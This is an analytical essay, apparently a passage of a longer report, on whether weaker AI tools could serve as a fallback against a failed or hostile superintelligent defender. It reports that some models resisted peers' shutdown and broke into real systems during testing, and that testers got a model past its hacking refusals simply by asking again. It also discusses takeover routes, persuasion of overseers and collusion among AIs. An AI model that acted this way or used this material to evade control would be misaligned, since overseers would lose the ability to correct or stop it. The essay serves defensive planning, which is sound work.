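| 10 | 5% | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 35% |

Cutting the reachable flaws to a tenth does far more good than halving what the tools miss, and leaves a reasonable chance of safety even against an attacker who finds everything. The real odds would be somewhat better if both sides mostly found the same easy flaws, since the tools would already have repaired many of those the attacker found. But a much stronger attacker would find the difficult ones too.

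Taking a system offline removes most routes into it, but seldom all of them. The plant control computers that Stuxnet targeted had no internet connection, and the malware is thought to have reached them on a USB drive. An offline network still needs repairs, spare parts and fresh data, and each of these is a possible way in. If a system only has to report readings, engineers can install a link whose hardware can only send data out.

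Offline systems are also harder to help. A water plant with no outside connection cannot use AI tools running in another city, so it needs its own copy and staff who can use it. Disconnecting a plant for the first time during an attack would be risky for the same reason, so drills should include running it offline.

### Does security finally favour the defender?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that attackers will run short of security holes in the long run, though many security professionals expect them always to find another. He points to a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, at least where developers use the best techniques, and to better ways of isolating the small part of a system that has to be trustworthy. If strong bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it before they release a program, leaving little for attackers to find.

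Buterin expects some bugs to survive, partly because it is hard to state exactly what people want a program to do and because companies will keep writing large amounts of code for unimportant jobs. But he thinks neither reason applies to flaws that would let an attacker take complete control of a machine that keeps people alive. He argues that if 100 million copies of a superintelligence could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.

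The main point in his favour is that a program contains a limited number of flaws. In the table above, the attacker's ability matters less as the number of reachable flaws falls. If that number reached zero, ability would not matter at all, because the attacker would have no flaw to use.

However, Buterin's argument depends on developers having bug-finding tools about as good as the attacker's. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs in the short term, and a fallback layer could face such an attacker. His trend line is also weak evidence, since it comes from an AI-generated survey and covers only top-quality techniques. Even if he is right that defenders will eventually have the advantage, they would gain it only after people had replaced the old software and hardware, which the repair figures suggest could take a long time.

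Flawless code would not stop every attack either. Martin reports in the article on Chismon's warning that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems while companies were testing the models. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. A program can work exactly as its developers intended and still admit anyone with the right password. Buterin also wants chips whose construction people can verify, because the processor itself could contain a backdoor.

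While it still works, the primary defender might write secure replacements for critical software, with machine-checked proofs, in months instead of decades. If people installed those replacements before the defender failed, the weaker tools would be defending systems with few flaws left for attackers to find. Buterin's argument therefore supports preparing defences in advance more than relying on weak tools to win after the failure.

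### If AI breaks the codes

The fallback layer would also rely on cryptography. Encryption keeps its messages secret, and digital signatures let a computer check that an update or order came from the right person. If an attacker could forge a signature, the tools might install the attacker's software even if every program worked perfectly.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of a signature scheme called HAWK. The scheme was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so a computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possibility at 128 bits, but only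 about seven months at 64 bits. Nobody had put HAWK into use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several codes meant to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the main US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures, but expects it to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards.

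AI can therefore strengthen cryptography as well as weaken it. The published discoveries have not broken the codes that a fallback layer would probably use, but they show that years of expert review may miss something that a stronger AI can find in days. An attacker who made such a discovery would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and the weaker tools might be unable to detect forged signatures.

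Builders could reduce the risk by requiring two signatures on each update that rest on different mathematics. For example, one could use lattices and the other only hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. An attacker would have to break both schemes, as long as the computers refused any update with only one signature. Otherwise the attacker could choose the weaker scheme.

People can protect their most important messages with a one-time pad, a code that no amount of intelligence can break. It combines each message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with the coded text, so an attacker can't work out which one was sent. People have to deliver the keys by hand and guard them, but a one-terabyte drive holds enough for 100 million messages of 10 kilobytes each. The pad doesn't stop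 someone from altering a message, so each one also needs a one-time authentication code, which can make a successful forgery as unlikely as people choose. These methods are too cumbersome for ordinary internet traffic, but a few hundred emergency sites could use them to send orders and confirm which copy of a tool is genuine.

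## Could the tools protect people from a hostile superintelligence?

A hostile primary defender could combine disease, cyberattack and physical force, and try to talk people out of resisting. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, predicts that superintelligence will far surpass people in science, economic ability and military ability. Its speed alone would put people at a severe disadvantage. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* runs as 100 million copies that think 2,400 times as fast as a person, so each copy could do 100 days of thinking during a one-hour emergency meeting. People could not foresee many of a hostile superintelligence's plans, and might not recognise one already under way. For these reasons, many writers on AI think that unaided humans would lose.

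Writers disagree about how much weaker AI would help. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, states that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, though Barak deliberately leaves out the hedges. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more doubtful. *Option control*, an essay Carlsmith has since replaced, calls it "worryingly plausible" that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. It also judges that people with weaker AI would probably fail to block every route to takeover while still getting useful work from the superintelligence. If the defender turned hostile, the task would be slightly easier because people would no longer want work from it.

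Carlsmith's replacement essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, leaves more room for weaker tools. Carlsmith still thinks that blocking superhuman strategies takes superhuman-quality thinking, but suggests that many less capable or more specialised systems could supply it if they were well organised and perhaps had human help. This is possible in principle, but nobody has tried it against a superintelligence.

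### Buterin's case for the defence

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* makes the fullest case that people could hold out against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin objects that in *AI 2027* the leading AI gains almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that people with that technology would also have much better medicine, sensors and local factories. They might even wear devices that could print and inject a treatment for a new infection.

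Buterin wants to spread these defences widely instead of relying on one powerful guardian to hunt for threats, because a hostile AI could take over a central system and use it to attack. An attack on a well-prepared world would have to get past cleaner air, rapid tests, secure software, and personal AI that warned people when someone was manipulating them. Buterin does not expect a clean victory, and he calls his arguments speculative. He claims only that the leading AI's ability to wipe everyone out depends partly on what people do beforehand.

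Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the sudden massacre in *AI 2027*, but he still thinks the outlook would be grim and doubts that passive protection can do enough. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy, though it may be acceptable for weaker ones not to be. A fallback layer is meant for the situation he considers unacceptable, in which the weaker systems are trustworthy and the strongest one is not.

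### Three conditions that a defender could undermine

Buterin names three preconditions for his countermeasures to save more than a small community of enthusiasts:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control them all.
- The attacker cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The attacker does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

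If the world had relied on one superintelligent defender, all three conditions could fail before anyone knew the defender was hostile. The first would already have failed if the defender ran the police, armies and drones, as Goertzel's Nanny would. Buterin thinks governments could either all depend on one supplier or choose locally developed and open-source systems. A fallback layer would therefore need some security forces, with their own equipment and communications, to stay outside the defender's control even if it could run them better.

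The second condition depends on the same preparations that help against any strong cyberattacker, such as secure software and fewer connections. A hostile defender would have an extra advantage because it might have written or maintained the software on both sides of a border. Two cities with separate control rooms would still fail together if both ran its code.

As for the third condition, the defender may have had decades to earn people's trust. After twenty years without a catastrophe, someone who wanted to spend money on resisting it might seem paranoid, or even dangerous. Losing one condition can also lead people to lose the others. For example, an AI that controlled most of what a city read might persuade the city council to give it control of the police.

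### Could the risk of failure deter an attack?

Buterin argues that people could be safer even if they could not expect to win. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it. In Carlsmith's similar account of an AI's incentives, the AI compares its best hostile plan with its best peaceful option, and the comparison depends on the plan's chance of success and on how bad failure would be.

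Suppose the AI values winning at W, a failed attack at F and carrying on peacefully at S. If p is its chance of winning, it attacks when

pW + (1 − p)F > S, or p > (S − F)/(W − F)

With W set at 100, some invented cases are:

| Situation | S | F | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already has most of what it wants, and people would shut it down if it failed | 90 | 0 | 90% |
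| It has only half of what it wants, and people would shut it down if it failed | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| It has most of what it wants, and survivors could do little to it | 90 | 80 | 50% |
| People are about to replace it | 5 | 0 | 5% |

The top row is the case Buterin has in mind. In the third row, the defences save lives but the survivors cannot strike back, so the AI would lose little by failing and is much less deterred. Air filters might keep millions of people alive, but an AI that still had its data centres and factories could try again. To deter an attack, people would need some way to make failure damaging to the AI, such as control over its power supply.

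The case in the bottom row is a problem for any backup. Once people discover that the defender is hostile and start replacing it, deterrence is weakest because the defender has little to lose by attacking, yet this is also when people most need deterrence to work.

Deterrence may also only postpone an attack. If the AI's advantage grows each year, it can wait until its chance of winning is high enough to make attacking worthwhile. People cannot rely on a bluff either, because a superintelligence would probably estimate that chance better than they could. They would need defences that worked, and would have to reveal to the AI some that they might prefer to keep secret.

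### A weaker adviser against a stronger persuader

Buterin suggests two ways to resist a very persuasive AI. People could get information from more varied sources, so that no single system controls what everybody sees. They could also use AI that runs on their own devices and works in their interests. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. Buterin doubts that everyone would adopt such tools quickly, so he would start with politicians, civil servants, programmers and others who make important decisions directly. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

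However, the adviser he describes is only "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent" than the persuader, so his case is weak evidence about a model that runs on a laptop and is several years out of date. Kokotajlo doubts that even the slightly weaker adviser would exist. In *AI 2027*, no rival company has AI that is both nearly as capable as the leader's and trustworthy. The Chinese rival's AI might be close enough in ability, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders would not trust it anyway.

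A much weaker tool could still check facts, such as whether a message came from the claimed sender or whether a quoted document exists. It could not reliably judge an argument too sophisticated for it to follow, and a superintelligence might mislead people using only true statements. The fallback layer would do better to limit what people can do in response to any argument. For example, staff could agree in advance not to reconnect the defender until they have completed a set of physical checks, however convincing a message is.

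Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, make a similar case for requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. They argue that an AI cannot count on persuading people and risks exposure with each attempt. Suppose it has a 20% chance of persuading any given person, and people respond independently. If three particular people must all agree, its chance of success is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if any three out of ten people can approve the action, so that the system still works when some are ill or dead, the AI can try all ten, and its chance of persuading at least three is about 32%.

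If half of those who refuse the AI also report it, and a report stops everything, the AI's chance of persuading three of the ten before anyone reports it drops to about 4%. The organisers should therefore make reporting quick and easy, and not punish false alarms.

These figures depend on the 20%, which is a guess, and on people responding independently. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the research behind Vermeer and Heitzenrater's article, describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a superintelligence and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky often succeeded, though some gatekeepers refused. A superintelligence would presumably do better. If it had an 80% chance of persuading each person, it would win over three particular people 51% of the time. If it found one argument that worked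 on everyone with the same training, adding more people with that training would hardly help. It would be safer to choose people with different backgrounds and keep them from all receiving the same messages.

### Would the defences be ready?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo allows that academics or small companies might eventually build a trustworthy AI of roughly human ability, but he thinks it would come too late and that the leading AI might sabotage the work through regulation and distractions. A fallback layer avoids part of this problem because an old model under close human direction doesn't have to be a loyal superintelligence and could exist before the defender does. But people would be giving up ability for trustworthiness, so the tools might still lose.

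Eli Lifland, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thinks that being able to tell whether an AI is misaligned may matter more than being able to build a trustworthy one. Hostile AIs would have to stop people from discovering how to check. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but an AI only somewhat better than people would have serious difficulty. Tools that helped scientists develop such a check early might therefore do more good than tools kept for fighting hostile AIs later.

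Demski's worry about withheld or shoddy defences also applies to Buterin's proposals, because the best AIs in *AI 2027* all belong to one coalition. More companies might not help much, since even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

Demski also argues that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any that people can think of. Showing that the biological attack in *AI 2027* would fail is therefore not enough to show that the tools would protect people. Suppose the tools could stop nine kinds of attack 95% of the time and a tenth kind only 20% of the time. They would stop 87.5% of attacks if all ten kinds were equally likely, but only 20% if the attacker knew their weakness and exploited it. People might not even have thought of the tenth kind. Defences that work against many kinds of attack, such as stored food and scattered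 settlements, only partly solve this problem.

Yudkowsky had not yet read Buterin's post and was replying to the general argument. He doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asked where to find the AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by conversations with chatbots (AI-induced psychosis), and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. He added that governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous even after the Covid-19 pandemic, let alone invested heavily in defences. The American DNA-screening policy of November 2026 is a partial counterexample, because it is meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened. But it has yet to take full effect, which supports Yudkowsky's point about timing.

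### Is six months too far behind?

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival, trustworthy superintelligence backed by a technology company could block any particular attack, such as a biological one. But he fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader would think of a strategy they had missed or would undermine their defences. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had trustworthy AI. He doubts this would happen, because making AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months.

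Tom Davidson answers that six months matters less if both sides need years to build physical infrastructure. Suppose the attacker needs T months to build what it needs for a takeover, and the defenders need equally long to build their defences but start L months later. When the attacker is ready, the defenders have finished

1 − L/T

of the work, or none of it if L is greater than T:

| Time that each side needs | Finished if defenders are 6 months behind | Finished if defenders are 24 months behind |
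|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 83% | 33% |
| 1 year | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |

Davidson's argument therefore holds only if building remains slow even with superintelligence. It also assumes that the defenders know what to build and that the attacker doesn't interfere while they build it. Even if building remains slow, the argument supports a fallback layer less well, because the fallback tools might be years behind.

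The one way a fallback layer can avoid the lag shown in the table is to start early. A town that installed air filters and local power five years before the defender turned hostile is not behind on those defences.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin and Davidson to each write a scenario of a few pages showing how the defence would succeed. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who would build the protective AI. In Kokotajlo's view, nobody would know how to build it before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be working against them. Writing such a scenario is useful for anyone planning a fallback layer because they have to say when each step would happen.

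### Would the tools take the attacker's side?

The tools might be capable enough to help but still collude with the hostile defender. Drexler has argued that people can prevent such collusion even among superintelligent systems. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of an earlier technical report, lists conditions that make collusion harder. The table's judgements about tools facing one dominant system are inferences from that list.

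| What makes collusion harder | Does it hold for tools facing a hostile defender? |
|---|---|
| The plan needs many systems to join | Usually not, because the defender may need no help |
| A single refusal ruins the plan | Only if people act on one tool's warning in time |
| The systems have different histories and goals | Yes, if people built the tools separately from the defender |
| The systems can communicate only through a few channels | Yes for offline tools, except when staff bring in new data |
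| Each system makes one-off decisions and sees little of what the others do | Yes, if staff reset the tools between tasks |
| The systems lack shared knowledge of the situation | In part, because staff must tell the tools something about the emergency |

In Drexler's design, many different systems compete to propose plans and find faults in them, while people make the choices. This gives the critics many chances to catch a deceptive system, as long as they are not all copies of one model.

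*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that leading models from several companies sometimes disobey their users to protect another AI from being shut down, so builders cannot assume that a weak or separately made tool would help people switch off the defender.

Even if Drexler is right, his argument does not show that the fallback layer would work. It concerns systems of similar ability that check one another, so the critics are capable enough to detect a superintelligent deception. Much weaker critics might be honest and still miss it. Preventing collusion stops the tools from helping a hostile defender, but it does not make them strong enough to defeat one that can act alone.

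In the discussion of Buterin's post, Lukas Finnveden warned that if there were several superintelligences and all of them were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might betray the others if people offered it a better deal, and that people could use legal institutions to make their promises believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which of several very capable AIs was lying. People facing a single hostile defender would have no rival superintelligence to bargain with.

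### Sending tools to hunt the attacker

All these defences leave the hostile system running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers ways to attack it. The study assumes a rogue AI is spreading around the world and looks for responses the United States could carry out quickly and alone.

Two of them use AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would need to be strong enough to beat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control or reliably sharing people's goals. Vermeer suspects that achieving both might be impossible. If a hunter had to wait ten minutes for a person to approve each step, an opponent thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent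 of more than two weeks to prepare. Letting the hunter act alone would remove the delay, but it would then no longer be a tool under human direction.

Vermeer sees one possible advantage for the hunter. A rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. A hostile primary defender would probably reverse this advantage, because it would already be running data centres with people's permission. People would first have to cut off its access to those data centres.

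The study's other two options are blunter:

- **Shutting down the internet.** There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything in time, although disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic.
- **Nuclear explosions in space.** The electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many machines, and other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for the start of a war.

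Vermeer warns that both would also damage systems that people needed for their own response. Fallback tools that worked offline in hospitals, power stations and emergency teams could reduce that harm and let people keep the internet down for longer. Weak tools may therefore be more useful for helping people live through a shutdown than for fighting the attacker directly.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, though AI tools look relatively more promising. He also concludes that preventing the crisis is much more important. Shutting down the AI itself is no more certain to work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

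### What the outcome depends on

The size of the capability gap may matter most. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that a defensive AI needs roughly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against to protect people indefinitely. If that is right, weaker tools can at best delay a superintelligence. Even equal ability might not be enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers attackers and defenders that are both powerful enough to take over the world. It recommends several layers of defense but still finds the balance between attack and defense uncertain.

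Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the best reason to think that a weaker side could partly defend itself, which is that computation, information theory and physics limit a superintelligence too. For example, no amount of computing power can break a correctly used one-time pad. *Hardening against AI takeover* replies that people have already got past several of the safeguards they favour, as when Stuxnet reached offline computers, and that a superintelligence might invent weapons from new science. These limits make a much stronger case for narrow jobs, such as keeping a message secret, than for keeping everyone alive.

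The gap could also grow quickly. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, Buterin noted that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same, but if growth is faster than that, a small lead widens. One simple formula for such growth makes ability proportional to 1/r, where r is the number of months until ability would become infinite. A follower six months behind then faces a leader ahead by a factor of

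(r + 6)/r

That is 1.1 when r is 60, 2 when r is 6 and 7 when r is 1. Real growth would have to slow before r reached zero, but the "second-strongest AI" in Buterin's argument might no longer be close to the strongest.

How much the tools could help depends partly on how much warning people had. With several years' notice that the defender was becoming hostile, people could disconnect plants, bring back older tools and build defences. With an hour's notice, they would have only what was already in place, and they might spend much of that hour working out what had happened. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US security officials found that identifying the attacker was a key need. A hostile defender might be the very system that officials would normally ask to identify an attacker.

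Even ample warning is of limited use if the attacker holds the physical power. Kokotajlo gives the example of a France whose power grid and networks could resist a superintelligent hacker. That might prevent a sudden defeat, but France would still have to beat a military of robots and drones built by the combined industries of America and China. Good advice from weaker tools would not make up for that. If people still controlled the weapons, factories and electricity, though, the tools might only need to help them coordinate.

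Finnveden suggested giving different military units AI systems from different companies, so that no single system commanded them all. But the systems might all be misaligned and cooperate with each other. Units that could fight without any AI would protect people more reliably, if they were strong enough to affect the outcome.

People disagree about what would count as success. Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would be harder than many people assume. If success means that some people survive the first attack, weaker tools and installed defences could plausibly decide the outcome.

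Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that had gained control would not need to hurry. It could, for example, force one part of the population to kill another, and past genocides show that this does not take advanced technology. *Hardening against AI takeover* describes a quicker route, in which an AI takes control by killing 1% of the world's people, or about 80 million, and frightening the rest into submission.

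Kokotajlo makes a similar distinction. He agrees that countermeasures like Buterin's could prevent a sudden, total victory by the AI if the three preconditions held, but he does not agree that they could stop it from winning the war. Unlike survivors of a pandemic, who can rebuild once the disease has died down, people who survived an attack by a hostile superintelligence could rebuild only if it had also lost the means to attack again.

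## Could keeping a fallback layer make people less safe?

A fallback layer could do harm even if nobody needs it. People might accept a riskier defender because the fallback exists, someone might use the tools to attack, and factions might fight over who commands them. The defender might also try to restrict the tools, for good reasons or bad ones.

### Careless because there is a backup

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. The joint had two rubber seals (O-rings), and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA already had evidence that the second seal was unreliable. Rising pressure made the joint open slightly, and above about 40% of the maximum expected pressure the second seal might not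 work. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center stopped classifying the joint as redundant in December 1982. But managers still thought of the second seal as a backup in all but the worst cases, and some documents kept the old classification long afterwards.

The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. A NASA official argued that the second ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the first. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), thinks the managers took a bigger risk because they believed they had a backup. They did not consider that cold might weaken both rings at once, Sagan notes in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. The Commission put more weight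 on Thiokol's wish to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations can be true, since a backup gives people under pressure a respectable reason to go ahead.

AI companies might reason in the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race to advance AI under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. A fallback layer that made disaster seem less likely could therefore encourage a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a related effect, in which spending on safety reduces the harm from each unit of AI that firms sell but can also increase sales, and with them the number of accidents. Which effect is larger depends on the costs.

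Studies of real behaviour give mixed results. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home, though the net effect on transmission was unclear. Some cyclists ride faster in helmets, but a meta-analysis cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that helmets reduced injuries overall.

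Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a closer comparison because critics fear that having it as a backup would weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* found no evidence of this effect in a group experiment. Surveys mostly agree, according to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, but they reveal little about how companies and governments would behave. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will use the technology as an excuse for inaction, but supports research on it. Companies and governments would also decide how much to trust a superintelligent defender, so the surveys are only mildly reassuring.

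### Chalk for a doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a general argument against safety measures. A climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a height that might kill her instead of one that would break a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse. The version for AI has four premises:

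1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By a failure, they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful people expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

A fallback layer nearly meets the first premise, since people would build one only if they thought the defender might fail. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. The second premise is plausible for a hostile failure, where the tools might lose anyway. It is weaker for an outage, because good tools could limit the damage even if the defender had been very powerful. Few people would reject the fourth premise.

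The third premise is the doubtful one. Chalk takes the climber higher, but a grain store or an old AI model makes the defender more powerful only if having it leads people to give the defender more power or keep it running for longer. The layer could also have the opposite effect. People who begin to doubt a defender can risk switching it off if they have other working tools, but not if they depend on it completely. A fallback layer would therefore make a pause easier. A reader quoted in *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, a LessWrong discussion, complains that the argument overlooks pausing as a safety measure.

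Cappelen and colleagues distinguish chalk from a safety net, which softens the fall. They accept ordinary safety nets unless the nets encourage faster development of powerful AI. But they doubt that a net could save people from the worst AI disasters, because it depends on fallible people and equipment, and because undoing damage takes much finer control than causing it.

They also warn that a safety net can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the harm from a failure grows with the square of the defender's age, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average harm rises to (25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125.

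How much overconfidence people can afford depends on how good the net is. If the tools prevent a share s of the harm, but people's trust in them multiplies the expected harm by k, the layer does more good than harm only when

k(1 − s) < 1

With invented values for s, the limits are:

| Failure | Harm the tools prevent | The layer backfires if overconfidence multiplies expected harm by more than |
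|---|---|---|
| Outage | 80% | 5 |
| Missed threat | 50% | 2 |
| Hostile failure | 5% | 1.05 |

Success in outage drills could therefore be dangerous if it made people worry less about a hostile defender. A sensible rule would be to approve the defender only if it would be acceptable without a fallback layer. Officials should also publish separate test results for each kind of failure, and stop calling a tool a backup as soon as it fails its test.

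### Tools that can also attack

A program that finds software flaws for people to repair can also find them for attackers. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban users, but developers of open-weight models have no such control, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

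How much danger a fallback layer adds depends on what attackers already have. If they can download equally good models elsewhere, restricting access to an old general model achieves little. Restricting access matters more for specialised tools, such as one that designs viruses or holds maps of a country's power network. The danger also depends on when the tools are misused. A working defender might stop most attackers who used them, but during an outage those attackers would face only the fallback layer.

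There are three main ways to look after the tools:

| Custody | Misuse | Loss | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone can misuse them | Very unlikely, with copies everywhere | Nobody can take every copy, but a hostile defender can study them |
| One government | Few people have access, but the government could use them as a weapon | One attack, accident or order could remove them | Whoever seizes the government gets the only copy |
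| Several independent custodians | More places for thieves to try | All the custodians would have to lose them | The others still have copies |

Suppose that, over 20 years, each custodian has a 20% chance of losing the tools and a 2% chance of letting someone misuse them, all independently:

| Custodians | Chance that all lose the tools | Chance of at least one misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
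| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

Three custodians is the best number here if loss and misuse are equally bad. Aircraft designers face a similar choice. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it could also explode and destroy the other engines. Boeing gave the 777 two engines partly because its analysis showed a lower risk of serious accidents than with three or more, according to the passage from Sagan in Farnam Street.

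Extra custodians help less if they share a weakness, such as the same brand of safe. They may also be less careful because each relies on the others, which Sagan calls social shirking. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site that kept adding guards. The results supported two of the three ways Sagan thinks redundancy can backfire, including failures with a common cause. Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied Sagan's argument to Pakistan, warning that a second nuclear arsenal outside its normal depots would be dangerous.

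The tools in the layer do not all need the same access rules. People could publish asteroid software, proof checkers and food rationing plans, because these would be hard to misuse and would benefit from outside inspection. A few custodians could hold the tools for attacking networks or designing organisms, if the layer needs such tools at all.

### Who may declare that the defender has failed?

A fallback layer needs someone with the authority to declare an emergency, and people can abuse that authority. The day after a fire gutted the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree suspending civil liberties and used it to arrest opponents. A faction could similarly announce that the defender had turned hostile, cut it off and take command of the tools. Few people would be able to check the claim, and the faction could dismiss the defender's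 denials as lies.

Shared authorisation makes this harder. Suppose five custodians each hold a key, and each has a 10% chance of joining the faction and a 20% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency, all independently. The number of keys needed to start the tools then makes a large difference:

| Keys needed | Chance the faction has enough | Chance that too few custodians are reachable |
|---|---|---|
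| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three keys gives good protection against both dangers. Requiring all five would allow a single custodian to block the response.

Collecting keys also takes time, and the delay does the most harm when an outbreak is growing quickly or a hostile system thinks much faster than people do. Staff may also bypass a procedure that slows them down. Design specialist Don Norman writes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the most dedicated workers prop open locked doors and write down difficult passwords. Custodians who had to assemble for every drill might start keeping their keys together in one drawer.

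More dangerous actions should require keys from more custodians. One custodian could turn on air filters or start an epidemic model, while any attack on the defender's data centres would need four. The people who declare the emergency should be different from those who command the tools, so that people don't gain power by declaring a false emergency. The declaration should also expire after a few days unless a separate body, such as a court or parliament, renews it.

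Independent custodians could also come to fear each other. If one country starts its cyber tools because it thinks the defender has failed, another may mistake this for an attack and respond. Nuclear powers have faced a similar danger. According to a Hudson Institute paper, false alarms have occurred, and the United States and Russia keep forces they can launch before an incoming attack lands. Custodians could reduce the danger by warning each other before a start-up, holding joint drills and making offensive tools impossible to use at short notice. These steps would cause some delay, but mostly for the tools that could do the most damage by mistake.

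### When the defender wants the tools locked away

A defender that was working well might reasonably object to parts of the fallback layer. If it discovered that thieves were close to stealing a virus-design program, it would be right to ask people to lock the program away. A hostile defender would also want the tools removed, and would give the same reason. Goertzel's Nanny was supposed to block technologies that threatened its mission, and those could easily include the tools for replacing it.

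People cannot settle this by judging how sincere the defender seems. They could instead agree on rules while they still trust it:

- **A protected reserve.** The defender may never touch certain items, such as sealed old models, offline radios, proof checkers and the switches that cut it off. People should leave highly dangerous tools out of the reserve, so that the defender has no good reason to object to it.
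- **Evidence that people can check.** The defender must show the danger in a way that staff can reproduce on their own machines.
- **Locking, not deleting.** Custodians carry out any restriction themselves, and they can reverse it.
- **A minimum level of protection.** The layer must still pass its drills after each restriction. Otherwise, ten reasonable requests that each removed a tenth of what was left would leave only 35% of it.

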